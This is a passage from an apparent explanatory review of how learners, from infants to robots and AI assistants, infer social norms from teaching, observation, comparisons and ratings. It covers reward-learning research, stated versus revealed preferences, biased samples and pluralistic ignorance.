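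Memory experiments are also hard to interpret. In research that Thiele and colleagues review, Japanese nine-month-olds noticed when a toy had moved or been swapped for another, but after eye contact they responded mainly to the swap. This fits the idea that teaching directs infants' attention to lasting features rather than temporary ones such as location. But Thiele and colleagues' own experiments suggest that infants need not be addressed themselves.

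In *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, Heyes (2016) doubts that any of these tendencies evolved for teaching. Newborns who look longer at a face with a direct gaze may just prefer faces, since direct gaze makes a picture look more like a typical face. Infants like people who respond to them, but newly hatched quail also prefer a call that answers their own. Heyes thinks that infants inherit general tendencies to bond and to learn from others, and that experience in a particular culture turns these into a readiness to be taught. Her argument leaves open how much older children rely on this readiness.

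### Copying people who do things the usual way

Three-year-olds do not always need teaching signals. In the 2011 block-pushing experiment, they protested just as often when the adult had ignored them. In *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, Oláh and Király (2019) asked whether such signals affect whom children copy.

Forty-five three-year-olds watched films of two women. One ate with a fork and cut paper with scissors. The other combed her hair with the fork and used the scissors to cut up a banana, just as confidently and effectively. Each woman then built a tower from coloured blocks, one using a double yellow block for the middle and the other using two single ones. Both women waved, said "Hi" and looked into the camera in the films shown to about half the children, but did none of these things in the films shown to the rest.

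Twelve children built the middle of the tower in their own way. Of the other 33, 26 copied the woman who had used the fork and scissors conventionally. The proportion was similar whether the women had greeted the child (13 of 16) or not (13 of 17). Neither way of building the tower is better, so these children apparently chose whom to copy based on how each woman had used the fork and scissors.

The greeting may have made no difference because the experimenter had already told every child to pay close attention to the films, which could have made both versions feel like a lesson. With so few children, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. No child had to choose between an unconventional woman who was teaching and a conventional one who was not. The children may also have thought the unconventional woman was silly or ignorant, rather than from a group with different customs.

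According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* (2017), children copy useless steps more faithfully when a teacher says "this is how we do it" than when the teacher says "this is how she always does it". The child can learn from a few words whether the steps are a shared convention or one person's habit, which might otherwise take many observations to work out.

### What a lesson leaves out

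Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, studied what children infer from what a teacher does not show. They built a toy out of plastic pipes with four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and had a mirror inside. In the first experiment, 85 children aged four to six were introduced to the toy in one of four ways and then played with it alone.

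| What the adult did first | Different actions tried | Other functions found, out of three | Playtime spent on the squeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeaker | 4.00 | 0.72 | 68% |
| Taught it, then broke off to do something else | 5.30 | 1.3 | 53% |
| Set it off as if by accident, then repeated it | 5.90 | 1.2 | 38% |
| Showed no function | 6.15 | 1.15 | not measured |

Children who had received the full lesson explored least. Bonawitz and colleagues consider it sensible for these children to infer that the toy did nothing else, because a helpful adult who knew of other functions would have demonstrated them. An adult who finds the squeaker by accident may not know about the light, and one who stops partway through a lesson may have been about to show it. The full lesson taught children about the squeaker effectively but made them less likely to discover the toy's other functions.

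In the second experiment, 64 children either received the lesson themselves or watched the adult from about two metres away. Children who received the lesson tried 3.13 different actions on average, and those who saw the adult teach another child tried 3.94, not many more. Those who saw her teach their own parent tried 5.31, and those who saw her play with the squeaker for her own enjoyment tried 5.13. The bystanders seem to have reasoned that another child knows about as much as they do, so a lesson for that child would also be complete for them, whereas a lesson for a parent might leave out what grown-ups already know. They may also have paid less attention to a familiar parent than to an unfamiliar child, though they learned about the squeaker equally well in both cases.

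Third-party observers can therefore also learn from what a lesson leaves out, provided that the lesson suits someone like them.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated parts of this research with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy. When an adult demonstrated one function and said "This is how this toy can be played with!", children then tried an average of 4.44 kinds of action. When children found a function themselves and the adult then said the same thing, they tried 5.75. In the two conditions without teaching, they tried about 6.1. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can complement each other. Their result also fits the earlier explanation, because an adult who merely comments on a child's discovery has not chosen what to show, so the child can infer little about what the adult knows from the functions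 that remain hidden. The evidence is less clear for discoveries than for actions, since the number of other functions children found did not differ reliably among these four conditions.

Suppose a care home assistant thinks it equally likely that opening the blinds is or isn't part of the morning round. If it is, a colleague teaching her the round would include it nine times in ten, while a colleague just doing the work would open them in front of her only two times in ten, because someone else has often done it already. If it isn't, nobody opens them. After a lesson that leaves out the blinds, the chance that they are part of the round falls from 50 to 9 per cent. After one ordinary round without them, it falls only to 44 per cent. She would have to watch about ten independent ordinary rounds without the blinds to learn as much as she would from one lesson without them.

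What an omission means also depends on what the lesson is about. A step missing from a lesson on the routine is probably unnecessary, and a button the teacher never presses probably does nothing. A shortcut missing from a lesson on where staff may walk is probably forbidden. These inferences depend on the teacher knowing the subject, having time to finish and remembering what a beginner doesn't know. A colleague who has avoided the armchair by the window for ten years may not think to mention it when she shows an assistant around the lounge. If the assistant trusts the tour to be complete, he will be more likely to sit in that chair.

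## When observation conveys more than ratings, and when less

A learner who watches people work or teach sees only the acts they choose to perform. A rater can also judge acts that nobody nearby would perform, but only if someone thinks to ask about them. Whether a learner gets more information from observation or ratings therefore depends on what people do and which questions the designers think of.

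### How comparisons and ratings work

Most systems that learn from human judgements ask people to compare two pieces of behaviour. The standard model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the noisy-choice formula with only two options. If trajectories A and B have total rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β · R(A)) / [exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))]

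With β at 1, a rater picks A over B half the time if the two are equally good, 73 per cent of the time if A is 1 point better, 88 per cent if it is 2 points better and 98 per cent if it is 4 points better. If 88 per cent of answers favour A, a learner can therefore infer that A is worth about 2 points more than B.

A comparison between two options depends only on the difference between their rewards, so it cannot show whether either option is good. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that someone comparing two poor performances can at best call them equal, whereas someone rating them can mark both as bad. A rating can also convey more information, since a choice between two options conveys at most one bit and a grade on a ten-point scale at most 3.3 bits.

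*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual model of ratings, in which each rater has thresholds on the reward scale. The grade depends on where the behaviour's total reward, plus some random error, falls among them. Suppose the threshold between "bad" and "neutral" is −1 and that between "neutral" and "good" is 1. Behaviour worth 0 points then gets "neutral" 46 per cent of the time, and behaviour worth 2 points gets "good" 73 per cent of the time.

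Thresholds vary from person to person, so ratings are less absolute than they look. Kharyal and his co-authors asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots using as many grades as they liked, and the raters used anywhere from 4 to 12. A learner that doesn't know a rater's thresholds can't tell whether a rating came from a strict rater watching good behaviour or a lenient one watching bad behaviour.

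### Why comparisons can leave less ambiguity

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the same is true of comparisons. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons nevertheless leave fewer possibilities open than unlimited demonstrations. They write the total reward of a trajectory ξ as w · Φ(ξ). Φ(ξ) adds up the trajectory's features, such as minutes spent and people jostled, and w gives the weight of each feature. If a rater who never makes mistakes prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻, then:

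w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

Each answer rules out all the weights under which the rejected option, ξ⁻, would have been better. The measure of ambiguity is the volume of weights that remain after all the answers.

One demonstration gives a learner many comparisons, because a perfect demonstrator's route must be at least as good as every other route from the same starting point. A rater could provide each of those comparisons too, so a learner with the answers to all possible comparisons rules out everything that demonstrations rule out. It also learns how to rank two routes that the demonstrator would never take.

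Suppose a shopper is stuck behind someone slow in a narrow aisle. She can wait, say "excuse me" and squeeze by, or shove past in silence. If she always waits, watching her won't reveal whether saying "excuse me" is better than shoving. A robot that learns by watching her would need that information in a fire, when it can't wait. A person could provide it by rating the two options against each other once.

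The proof requires raters to be able to compare any two trajectories that are possible in the environment, including ones that start in different places. Neither raters nor demonstrators may make mistakes, and the true reward must be a weighted sum of features that the learner already knows. The proof also assumes that demonstrations don't fully determine the order of the inferior trajectories, since otherwise demonstrations and comparisons could be equally informative. If two trajectories tie for best, watching people take both reveals the tie, so comparisons can convey as much only if raters can answer "equal".

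The supply of answers is the least realistic assumption. A robot that takes ten steps, choosing among four directions each time, has about a million possible routes and 550 billion pairs of routes to compare. Many of those comparisons would be redundant, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. Larian and colleagues also tried small numbers of randomly chosen queries, from 1 to 20, in a grid world with two features. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number they tried. A single demonstration left only a narrow range of weights, and comparisons came close only after about 15 queries. The researchers expect comparisons to overtake demonstrations eventually.

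The assumption of perfect demonstrators also favours comparisons. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list which reward functions remain possible after different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Reward functions that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of someone who always chooses the best option | All those for which that behaviour is the best available |
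| Behaviour of someone who makes noisy choices | All those that would produce exactly the same choice frequencies |
| One error-free preference for A over B | All those that give A at least as much as B |
| The exact share of noisy answers that favour A over B | All those in which A's advantage would produce exactly that share |

An observer learns more when the demonstrator sometimes lapses, as the care assistant's colleague did by cutting through the lounge. If waiting is worth 0 points to the shopper, an "excuse me" −1 and a shove −4, the noisy-choice model with β at 1 predicts about 720 waits, 265 excuse-mes and 13 shoves in 1,000 encounters. These counts show the shopper's order of preference among all three options. Comparisons can still rank routes with different starting points, and they are much quicker, because a rater can judge a shove in the first minute, while an observer has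 to watch a thousand encounters to see 13.

### Two lessons from one shop

Suppose a supermarket is training a robot to restock shelves while customers are shopping. The robot loses 1 point for each minute it spends and *c* points each time it pushes past a person. It assigns equal probability to *c* being 0 or 4.

The robot watches a shopper cross the empty shop by the shortest route. She would have done so whatever she thought about pushing past people, so the robot learns nothing about *c*. The robot's makers then show a rater two clips of it in a crowded aisle. In one it pushes past a customer and finishes in one minute, and in the other it waits and finishes in three. Waiting is better by *c* − 2 points, so with β at 1 the rater prefers waiting 12 per cent of the time if *c* is 0 and 88 per cent of the time if *c* is 4. If the rater prefers the clip in which it waits, the robot should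 be 88 per cent sure that *c* is 4.

The comparison is informative because it shows a shop with people in it. Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave ambiguity that only a second environment removes. An empty shop has nobody to push past, so raters could compare every possible walk through it without revealing anything about courtesy. The robot could also have learned about courtesy by watching the same shopper on a busy Saturday, but its makers have the advantage of being able to film a crowded aisle whenever they like.

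Customers at the delicatessen counter don't form a visible line. When they arrive, they ask who was last and then stand wherever they like. Robot makers who had never seen this would write questions about standing in line and keeping a polite distance, and raters from another town would sensibly answer that the robot should join the end of the line. The raters' answers could be honest and still not reveal this custom.

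An observer would quickly notice the custom of asking who is last in the queue. Suppose that 95 per cent of arrivals ask where the custom exists, that 10 per cent ask where it doesn't, and that the observer initially thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it exists here. If the first three arrivals all ask, that probability rises to 46 per cent, and if a fourth asks, it rises to 89 per cent. In an hour at the counter, the observer might also see somebody walk straight to the front, and could tell from the glares that people object. Asking a regular customer "How does the queue work here?" would be quicker still, but the makers would first have to suspect that the answer was unusual.

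### Experiments with several kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six of the environments involve a simulated body learning to move, one is a robot-arm task and three are traffic scenes. The six kinds of feedback were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of a flawed attempt, descriptions (a score for a whole cluster of similar moments) and comparisons between two such clusters. The researchers generated 10,000 items of each kind, used them to train a network to predict rewards, and then trained an agent on the predictions.

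No people took part. A program derived the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward function, and expert agents supplied the demonstrations and corrections.

No kind of feedback was best everywhere. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did better on a swimming task, and at least one alternative usually matched or beat comparisons. However, each description contained the average true reward of a cluster of moments, which would be very hard for people to provide. Equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons also don't represent equal effort, since 10,000 demonstrations would take people far longer than 10,000 comparisons.

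The reward functions learned from demonstrations resembled the true one less than those learned from ratings or comparisons. Agents trained on them could still perform well, and a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance. Errors in a reward function may do no harm until the environment changes. When the researchers added noise to the feedback, it did more harm to ratings and comparisons than to demonstrations. Averaging the predictions from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on one running task, but did no better than a typical single kind on a walking task.

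Baur and colleagues combined feedback before learning the reward function instead of averaging afterwards. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how likely it is under a reward function R, and the system multiplies them:

P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R)

A stop is a supervisor's decision to halt an agent that has done badly for too long. Like a frown, it shows that the behaviour was unacceptable but not what would have been better.

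The researchers mapped what the system learned about a grid of 100 squares. After two demonstrations, its reward estimates were fairly certain along the expert's path and uncertain across large areas elsewhere. With 256 comparisons, it learned about more of the grid but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that agents merely passed through often. With 128 ratings, it found the goal but learned little about the squares around the goal.

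They then trained agents on the learned rewards in six environments. In this table, an agent that acts at random scores 0, and an agent trained on the true reward scores roughly 100. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
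| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Balancing a pole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

In the grids, the system received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings or 256 stops. One demonstration conveyed more than 64 comparisons in two of the grids, but much less in the grid with a trap.

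The agents in the last column also received more total feedback. When the researchers held the total constant, one informative kind of feedback often beat a mixture in the grids, while mixtures matched or beat the best single kind in the other three environments. All this feedback was simulated too, so the experiment cannot show how well the formulas describe real people.

Wrong assumptions about demonstrators lowered the combined method's score the most. In one test, the simulated demonstrator was less reliable than the system assumed, and the score fell to 38 per cent of its usual level in one grid and 50 per cent in another. Similar errors about comparisons, ratings or stops lowered the score by no more than about 10 per cent.

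### Learning values from comparisons and priorities from behaviour

Baur and colleagues use every kind of feedback to learn the same reward function. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work instead. Their method uses comparisons to learn what each value means in practice, and behaviour to learn how much weight a particular person gives it. In their example, a driver chooses between two routes:

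| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total for a driver who counts time double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

In the first stage, experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time. They give a degree of preference instead of just naming a winner:

y = exp(A(τ)) / [exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′))]

A(τ) measures how well route τ serves the value in question. The motorway scores 0.8 higher than the city centre on sustainability, so y is 0.69. This is the comparison formula again, but here y measures how much better one route is, not the chance that someone will pick it. A neural network learns scores that reproduce the experts' figures.

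The degrees matter because the method later trades one value off against another. If the learned fuel scores were ten times too large, they would still rank the routes correctly on fuel, but the method would choose the motorway for almost any driver. When a value is a weighted sum of *p* known features, comparisons among as few as *p* + 1 well-chosen routes are enough to learn it.

The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explain the driver's behaviour. One motorway trip shows only that the driver gives time at most 2.67 times the weight of fuel. Trips with other trade-offs narrow the range. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not use behaviour in the first stage because it reveals too little. If someone always picks action *a*, an observer cannot tell how *b* compares with *c*.

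They tested the method on a simulated fire, where professionalism can conflict with saving as many people as possible, and on a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments and three values. The learned values put random pairs of trajectories in the right order more than 98 per cent of the time in the fire and every time on the roads. The method also recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly, for example estimating 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601.

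The method was less accurate at estimating the drivers' weights. One simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads also saved fuel, so different weights led to nearly the same routes. The error would matter in a city where the fastest roads use the most fuel.

These tests were easier than real life because the comparisons and the drivers were simulated, and the researchers gave the algorithm each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of trips. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what sustainability means and differs only in how much they care about it. It represents norms only through their consequences, such as the risk of a penalty, so a driver who believes in the speed limit would look the same as one who fears a fine.

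### Cost, stakes and rare acts

Ordinary behaviour takes little extra work from the people observed, since they shop and queue whether or not a machine is learning from them, but someone still has to record it and get their permission. Demonstrations staged for a machine take much more time and skill. Each rating takes a little effort, and a comparison takes longer than a single rating because the rater has to watch two clips. The eight people in the study by Kharyal and colleagues put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 after providing up to 200 ratings. None of them made comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons are easier, though the researchers cite earlier work in which people found ratings less effort.

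People rarely do what a norm forbids, so an observer sees few forbidden acts. Raters can judge simulations of such acts without anyone being harmed, but only if someone includes the acts in the questions. One of Larian and colleagues' experiments used 50 small worlds containing lava. When queries were picked at random, the system learned less from comparisons of two routes than from emergency stops, because random routes seldom differed in whether they touched the lava, while supervisors tended to stop the agent just before it reached the lava. When an algorithm chose the worlds and queries for the information they would add, comparisons left almost no errors in ten worlds that the system had never seen. The algorithm could identify informative queries because it knew what the dangers were, which people writing questions about an unfamiliar community do not know.

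Raters also have little at stake. A rater who prefers the clip in which a shopper waits doesn't lose the two minutes that the shopper does. A customer who glares at a queue-jumper has more at stake than the rater but less than the shopper, since the glare might start an argument. Behavior is therefore better evidence than ratings of what people will put up with for the sake of a norm. But, like the commuter's choices on the station steps, it may have reasons that an observer can't see.

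### What people do and what they endorse

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report themselves, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, whereas revealed preferences come from behaviour under real constraints. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a 2001 paper by List and Gallet as evidence that the two differ systematically in people.

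Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well an AI predicted people's decisions about risk from their past choices and from their written instructions. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Each participant was paid according to one choice from the new pairs, made by either the participant or an agent. The copy with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time and the copy with the instructions 71 per cent. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

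AI-written instructions worked about as well as the choices, so the information can be put into words, but people find that hard. Participants were also no better than chance at picking which of the two agents would serve them better. However, the gap is small, at three percentage points, and about a quarter of participants communicated better through their instructions.

Some of this gap is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot explain. Raters can use it too, since they can mark the better of two answers without giving a reason. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared 1,396 people's stated priorities with their ratings of 29,347 chatbot answers. People who said that a quality mattered to them favoured models that others perceived as strong in it, but not answers that scored higher on measures of it computed from the text. Their stated principles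 would therefore have been a poor predictor of which concrete features they rewarded.

People may also misjudge their own reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants who based their decisions on very few factors reported using more.

None of these studies compared conduct with ratings for a norm, where the gap could be wider because people want to look good. For norms, the gap is also informative. Suppose 88 per cent of raters say the robot should wait in the crowded aisle, but only 60 per cent of shoppers wait there themselves. With β at 1, the ratings imply a penalty of 4 points for pushing past someone, and the conduct implies a penalty of 2.4.

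Lazzati and Metelli combine evidence by keeping only the reward functions that fit all of it, but no function would do so here. A learner could keep 4 as the single figure by assuming that shoppers are careless, with a β of 0.2, but that would treat their conduct as noise. Averaging the two figures would give a number that describes neither what people do nor what they approve of. The robot needs an estimate of what people do to predict when customers will push past it, and a separate estimate of what they approve of to decide whether to push past them.

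### Conditions that favour each source

| What the learner needs to know | Better source | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| What people here usually do | Observation of behaviour | The people it watches are like the people it will meet |
| A custom that the designers have never heard of | Observation of behaviour | The custom comes up while the learner is watching |
| Whether people keep a norm when it costs them something | Observation of behaviour | The learner can tell what the cost was |
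| Whether people approve of a common act | Ratings, or reactions to other people | The raters belong to the community and answer honestly |
| How to rank acts that people rarely or never perform | Comparisons | Somebody includes those acts in the questions |
| Whether all the available options are bad | Ratings | The learner knows roughly how strict each rater is |

When the learner can ask only a few questions, a competent demonstrator usually conveys more than a rater, as in Larian and colleagues' grid. But comparisons can cover situations that no demonstrator would enter if the learner can ask thousands of well-chosen questions. The learner's abilities also matter, and direct feedback may suit current language models better than observation, since those in NormGym revised their beliefs mainly after their own violations.

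When a learner can use both observation and ratings, it makes sense to observe first, because observation shows which questions to ask. After an hour at the delicatessen counter, the supermarket's robot would learn that customers ask who was last. It would probably not learn what to do when the counter assistant calls for the next customer and the person ahead has gone to the cheese aisle. The makers could then film the robot stepping forward in one video and letting the absent customer keep their place in another, and ask regular customers which they prefer.

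## When the observed behaviour is unrepresentative

The supermarket's robot can learn the right custom from an hour of watching the delicatessen counter only if the customers it watches are like the ones it will later serve. If a coach party of tourists fills the shop that morning, the robot will learn how tourists queue. Its sample is then unrepresentative, meaning that its makeup differs systematically from the community or situations the robot must deal with. Gathering more observations in the same way reduces random error but does not correct a systematic difference.

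### Four faults in a sample

Suppose a city wants a robot to learn how people treat litter in a park. The robot needs to know how often people drop litter, averaged over everyone who uses the park and every occasion on which they have something to throw away. Its records can depart from that target in four ways:

| Fault | How the sample differs from the target | In the park |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong people | Some kinds of people make up a larger share of the sample than of the community | The robot works in the mornings and mostly sees dog walkers |
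| Wrong acts | The learner notices some acts more readily than others | A crisp packet landing on the path is easier to spot than one going into a pocket |
| Wrong situations | The sample contains some circumstances more often, or less often, than the learner will meet them | The robot has never worked on a festival day, when the bins overflow |
| Effect of being watched | The same people would act differently in the same circumstances if nobody were watching | People see the robot's camera and look for a bin |

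The care assistant who spent her first month on nights had seen the wrong situations. Faults can also occur together and partly cancel out, as when the camera discourages littering but the robot misses most of the people who use the bins.

If the robot sees every kind of person, act and situation at least sometimes, it can correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to whatever it sees too rarely. But weighting can't correct for people behaving differently when they are watched, because the robot has no records of how they behave unobserved.

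### Litterers who stand out

Of 1,000 visitors to the park, 100 drop litter and 900 do not. The robot notices half of the litterers but only a tenth of the others, so its records contain 50 people who littered and 90 who didn't. Litterers make up 10 per cent of the visitors but 36 per cent of the people in the records. In general, if *p* is the true share of litterers and the learner is *v* times as likely to notice them, their share of the observed people is:

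q = p·v / (p·v + 1 − p)

With *p* at 0.1 and *v* at 5, *q* is 0.5/1.4, or 0.36. Watching for longer doesn't bring this figure closer to *p*. After the robot has noticed 100 people, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 45 per cent. After 10,000 people it runs from 35 to 37 per cent, so the robot assigns high confidence to a figure more than three times the true one.

The correction is to count each observed litterer as 1/v of a person. The 50 litterers then count as 10, and 10 out of 10 + 90 is the correct 10 per cent. But the robot has to know *v*, and the answer depends heavily on it:

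| Assumed visibility of litterers (*v*) | Estimated share who litter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5% |

The robot's records contain only people it noticed, so all four rows fit them equally well, and the value of *v* has to come from another source. Park staff could film everyone who passes one bench for an afternoon and check which of them the robot recorded. They could also follow 100 visitors chosen at random, which would typically give a range of about 4 to 16 per cent. This range is much less precise than the robot's estimate from 10,000 people, but it includes the true figure.

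### A few accounts that write most of the posts

On social media, people who post a lot are far more visible than people who mostly read. Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel compared social media to a funhouse mirror in a 2024 paper because it distorts people's perception of norms. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10 per cent of users produce over 90 per cent of political content online. If so, those users each produce, on average, at least 81 times as much political content as other users, so their *v* is at least 81. In *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*, an interview published by Yang, Young and Vela, Van Bavel said that people with extreme views post the most, so anyone who logs in gets a false impression of what the average person believes.

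In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) compared the guesses of 1,090 Americans with platform records. Over 18 months, 3.1 per cent of active Reddit accounts posted at least one comment that a Google classifier rated as severely toxic. Those accounts wrote 33.3 per cent of everything on the site, toxic or not, which makes *v* about 16. Participants guessed on average that 41 per cent of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment.

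In the first of the three studies, participants guessed that 38 per cent of accounts had posted toxic comments and that these accounts wrote 38 per cent of all content. Their guess about the share of content was nearly right. Lee and colleagues suggest that people encounter roughly the amount of toxic content they expect, but think it comes from far more accounts than it does.

Other explanations are possible. Readers can't see which accounts have ever posted a toxic comment, so it is unclear how they could have estimated those accounts' share of the content. People also tend to overestimate the size of small groups in general. Those who spent more time on Reddit were no more accurate, which could mean that more reading only supplies more of the same skewed sample, or that the guesses had little to do with reading Reddit. The size of the error also depends on the definition of toxic. The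 3.1 per cent figure is based on comments that about nine people in ten would call severely toxic. If five in ten is enough, 33 per cent of accounts posted such a comment, and the average guess was only 8 percentage points too high.

The pattern of connections in a group can skew what its members see even if everyone posts equally often. *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* points out that this can systematically bias what people infer about their peers. In an extreme case, nine people all have the same person as their only friend. If that person smokes and the others don't, nine of the ten people will find that all their friends smoke.

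### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group systematically misjudge one another's attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, distinguishes two causes. In large groups, people may see an unrepresentative set of members. In a 1972 study, students at Vassar College overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and staff were the most vocal. In small groups, people may see everyone but be misled by how they behave. For example, a student who is lost in a lecture keeps quiet for fear of looking stupid, sees that nobody else is asking questions, and concludes that the others understand.

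Meeting more people helps much more with the first cause than with the second. A newcomer who talks to more Vassar students will eventually meet the quiet ones, but attending more lectures will only show them more students keeping quiet. The first cause can also lead to the second. Once a vocal minority has persuaded the majority that they are the ones outnumbered, the majority may start to act like the minority, and then even a perfect sample of public behaviour will be misleading.

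*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a national survey of about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Saudi Arabia. 82 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but 92 per cent guessed that the figure was lower. Only 4 per cent had a wife who worked outside the home, so an observer who counted working wives could easily have concluded that the men disapproved.

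The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some respondents a list of political positions and asked only how many they supported, which concealed their views on individual positions. For some of these men, the list included the statement about women working. Their average count exceeded that of the others by an amount that implied 80 per cent support for the statement, close to the share who agreed when asked directly.

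In a separate experiment with 500 men in Riyadh, the researchers told half of them how many others in their session had agreed with the statement. Of these men, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service instead of taking a gift card, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. The misperception was therefore one reason the men had acted against their own views.

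Similar gaps exist elsewhere, although correcting them doesn't always have much effect. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. They underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from 7.5 per cent in Indonesia to 20.8 per cent in Brazil, and telling them the true figures changed little. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that people in the United States put support for major climate policies at 37 to 43 per cent when it was two-thirds or more. These errors may arise partly because people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess closer to 50, but that alone would not take an estimate of 66 per cent down to 43.

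Reactions to violations can mislead an observer in the same way. *Perception and misperception of social corrections* reports that people in British and Arab Gulf samples misjudge how others feel about challenging posts that go against gender equality and social inclusion. If people stay silent because they wrongly expect others to resent the criticism, a learner will take their silence as evidence that the post was acceptable.

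Whether unrepresentative behaviour misleads an observer depends on what the observer is trying to learn. A machine that watched the Saudi men would have been right to conclude that they expected disapproval, but wrong to conclude that most of them disapproved.

### Signs about past thieves

People who report on behaviour also choose which part of it to mention. At Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, official signs warned that visitors were stealing 14 tons of petrified wood a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that this warning encouraged theft by telling visitors how common it was. They put one of four signs at the start of each of three paths and left 20 pieces of wood along the way. Every two hours they counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. Over five weeks, 2,655 visitors passed.

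| Sign | Pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | 1.67% (5 of 300) |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | 5.33% (16 of 300) |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% (15 of 300) |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 7.92% (19 of 240) |

Theft was highest with the sign about past thieves, and reliably higher than with the other three signs combined. But the counts are small, and one visitor who took several pieces could have noticeably changed a percentage. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. Cialdini and colleagues report no condition without a sign, so their figures don't show whether the last sign increased theft or merely failed to prevent it. A separate field experiment in the same park, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National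 Park*, recorded a theft rate of 2.1 per cent in its control condition. This is some evidence that the sign increased theft, if the two sets of measurements are comparable.

Both signs about past visitors could be true, because a small share of a very large number of visitors is still many people. A visitor who reads only that many people steal may misjudge the descriptive norm, even though the statement is true. If the visitor then takes a piece, stealing becomes slightly more common, which brings the actual norm a little closer to what the visitor believed.

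### An assistant that learned to share

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an assistant built on an early version of GPT-4 could infer a group's sharing norm from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. The other players were also language models, instructed to be selfish, altruistic or fair. After each round of games, a model read the record and rewrote the assistant's policy in words. A fresh copy of the model then played by that policy.

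When all the players had the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one rewrite. This was an easy test, because selfish players always offered nothing and altruistic ones always offered everything. When altruistic players were also rude, the assistant learned more slowly and had not fully matched their offers after five rounds.

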